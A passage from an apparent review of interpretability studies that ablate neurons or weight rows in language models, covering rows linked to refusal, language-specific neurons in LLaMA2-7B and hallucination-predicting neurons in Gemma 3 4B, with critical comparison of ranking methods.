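Relevance propagation divides the model's output score among the units that contributed to it, working back layer by layer. Relevance propagation and integrated gradients gave less stable rankings than the two methods based on activations, but they were far better at finding rows the model could do without. The typical size of an activation changes little from one sample of text to another, so ranking by size is repeatable even when size is a poor guide to a unit's effect.

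The researchers then looked for rows whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests. After they removed rows selected by relevance propagation, LLaMA-3.1-8B refused 93% of requests related to crime, compared with 26% after they removed the same number of random rows from each layer. For medical requests, the figures were 77% and 0.3%. The choice of rows within a layer therefore matters. Removing the most active rows instead reduced refusals of hateful requests from 49% to 12%.

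The intervention was less specific than it appears from these figures. The edited models also refused 57% to 88% of a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, up from 30%. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell by 22 to 34 points in the models edited to refuse hateful or criminal requests.

Integrated gradients and relevance propagation both selected rows that produced refusal, but the rows were largely different. The Jaccard index between their top 1% of rows was 3–6%, which means that about 6–11% of the rows in each set were also in the other. The researchers conclude that many sets of rows are sufficient to produce refusal, and explicitly don't claim that any one set is necessary or unique.

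The researchers call this redundancy, but removing either set of rows makes the model refuse harmful requests, so compliance seems to depend on both sets. If either set were enough on its own, the model would still comply without the other. Alternatively, compliance could depend mostly on the few rows that the sets share. Removing only the shared rows would test this.

### Neurons for particular languages

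In *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026), a score based on estimated effects also beat one based on activations. Le and Li looked for neurons specific to English, Chinese and Vietnamese in the MLP blocks of LLaMA2-7B. Their method selects neurons whose relevance is concentrated in a few examples of one language but not of the others. They compared it with LAPE, which is based on how often neurons activate in each language, and with random neurons. The table gives accuracy in percent on one benchmark per language after zeroing each set.

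| Neurons zeroed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English, by relevance | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Chinese, by relevance | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Vietnamese, by relevance | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| English, by activation | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 |
| Chinese, by activation | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| Vietnamese, by activation | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Random, three sets | 42.5–44.9 | 31.7–32.7 | 36.0–36.8 |

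Removing neurons selected by activation had even less effect than removing random ones. This could happen if the selected neurons are active in one language and nearly inactive otherwise, since removing a rarely active neuron changes little. The result is hard to reconcile with the earlier comparison of language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, where a method based on activations found neurons that affected their own language almost 200 times more than other languages. That study measured changes in loss, which can reveal effects too small to change an answer on a multiple-choice test. It also replaced activations with averages from other languages instead of zeros.

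The neurons selected by relevance had large but not very specific effects. The Vietnamese set lowered English accuracy by 10.6 points, almost as much as the English set did (11.0). It lowered Vietnamese accuracy more than the English set did, but 22.3% is already below the 25% expected from guessing, so the true effect may be larger than the table shows. The Chinese set lowered Chinese accuracy by only 1.6 points, less than any random set did. Le and Li say that their method consistently outperforms random selection, but on their own measure of specificity the Chinese set scores 0.078 and its random control 0.153.

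Zeroing the same neurons in the chat version of the model gave a clearer result for Vietnamese. Accuracy fell by 12.0 points in Vietnamese, 2.9 in English and 2.2 in Chinese. A set of neurons found in one model can look more specific to a language in a closely related model, perhaps because chat training made the other languages less dependent on these neurons.

### Neurons that predict hallucinations

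Classifiers offer another way to select neurons. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that a tiny number of MLP neurons can reveal and control hallucinations, the false answers that language models invent. They asked Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only the questions it always or never answered correctly. They trained a classifier on each neuron's contribution to its layer's output, with a penalty that sets most of the classifier's weights to zero. Between four and nine of the model's 348,160 neurons kept a non-zero weight, depending on the dataset.

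These few neurons predicted hallucinations well on general trivia (AUROC 0.811) and very well on biomedical questions (0.974), but less well on questions from web searches (0.628). Ablating them had much smaller effects.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

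Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons they selected have a significant causal effect beyond that of random neurons in the same layers. But their significance test compares the ablated model with the unchanged one, not with the random control. On trivia, removing random neurons caused more than half the drop that removing the selected ones did. In MedGemma, removing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while removing the selected ones lowered it by half as much, so the selected neurons' effect is within the range that arbitrary changes can produce.

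Switching off the neurons made answers less accurate, which is also unexpected. If the neurons caused hallucinations, accuracy should have risen. One reason for the drop may be that the method keeps any neuron with a non-zero weight, including those whose activity predicts a correct answer. Cavus and colleagues did not test general ability after the ablation, and they acknowledge that general damage could explain the drop.

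The selected neurons are also not unique. Across the three datasets, 19 of the 22 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier left out. The kind of penalty used to train the classifier tends to keep one member of a correlated group more or less arbitrarily, and retraining on resampled data gave sets with average Jaccard indices of only 0.45 to 0.69. No neuron appeared in the sets for all three datasets. The activations contain information about hallucination, but the selected neurons may represent larger correlated groups.

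### What separates the successes from the failures

The more successful localisations tended to use a contrast close to the behaviour they tested. In the grammar study, the sentence pairs for selection and testing came from the same benchmark. Jamaa and colleagues instead selected units by comparing simple sums with slightly harder ones, then tested them on competition mathematics. Some of the difference between success and failure may therefore reflect how far the selected units had to generalise. Han and colleagues tested generalisation more strictly than the grammar study did, because they tested the neurons on other tasks.

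Results also vary between models more than the averages show. Ablating grammar units affected Gemma about 27 times as much as DeepSeek, and the neurons that Yona and colleagues localised for people and places passed both causal tests far more often in Qwen2.5-7B than in Llama or Mistral. The studies of language-specific and hallucination neurons used only one or two models, so their results may not hold for others.

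Several differences in method prevent a cleaner comparison.

| Study | Unit | Ranking | Main replacement value | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Residual-stream entry | Positive $t$ | Zero | Probability of each answer |
| *Different types of syntactic agreement* | Residual-stream entry | $t$ on absolute activations | Zero | Probability of each sentence |
| Jamaa and colleagues | Residual-stream entry | Positive $t$ | Zero | Letter the model writes |
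| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Residual-stream entry | Absolute $t$ | Zero | Probability of each answer |
| Han and colleagues | MLP neuron | Difference × gradient | Value from another prompt | Accuracy |
| *Faithfulness to Refusal* | Row of a weight matrix | Seven methods | Zero | Perplexity, refusals |
| Le and Li | MLP neuron | Relevance | Zero | Accuracy |
| Cavus and colleagues | MLP neuron | Classifier weights | Zero | Written answers |

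All four studies that ranked units by $t$ used entries of the residual stream. Han and colleagues used a different score and a different unit, so either change could explain their clearer results. Zeroing an entry of the residual stream removes contributions from every earlier block at once, while zeroing a neuron removes only one contribution. Specificity may therefore be easier to find in neurons, whatever the score. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* is consistent with this, since its sets of neurons were much more specific than its sets of attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

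*Faithfulness to Refusal* and *CRANE*, the two studies that varied the score while keeping the unit fixed, both found that estimated effects worked better than activation scores. But the activation scores they tested were average size and frequency of activation, neither of which is a usual anomaly score. Wu, Zhao and Chen did test a difference in activation, and it was better than activation times gradient at finding English-specific neurons.

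Han and colleagues' tasks would allow a fairer test. A researcher could record the MLP activations for the same pairs of prompts, rank the neurons once by $t$ and once by difference times gradient, and replace the activations of equally large sets with the same values. If replacing the neurons with the highest $t$ also harmed performance in their own domain far more than in the others, the choice of unit and prompts would explain much of the earlier failure. If it harmed all domains equally or not at all, the gradient would be the more likely explanation for Han and colleagues' success.
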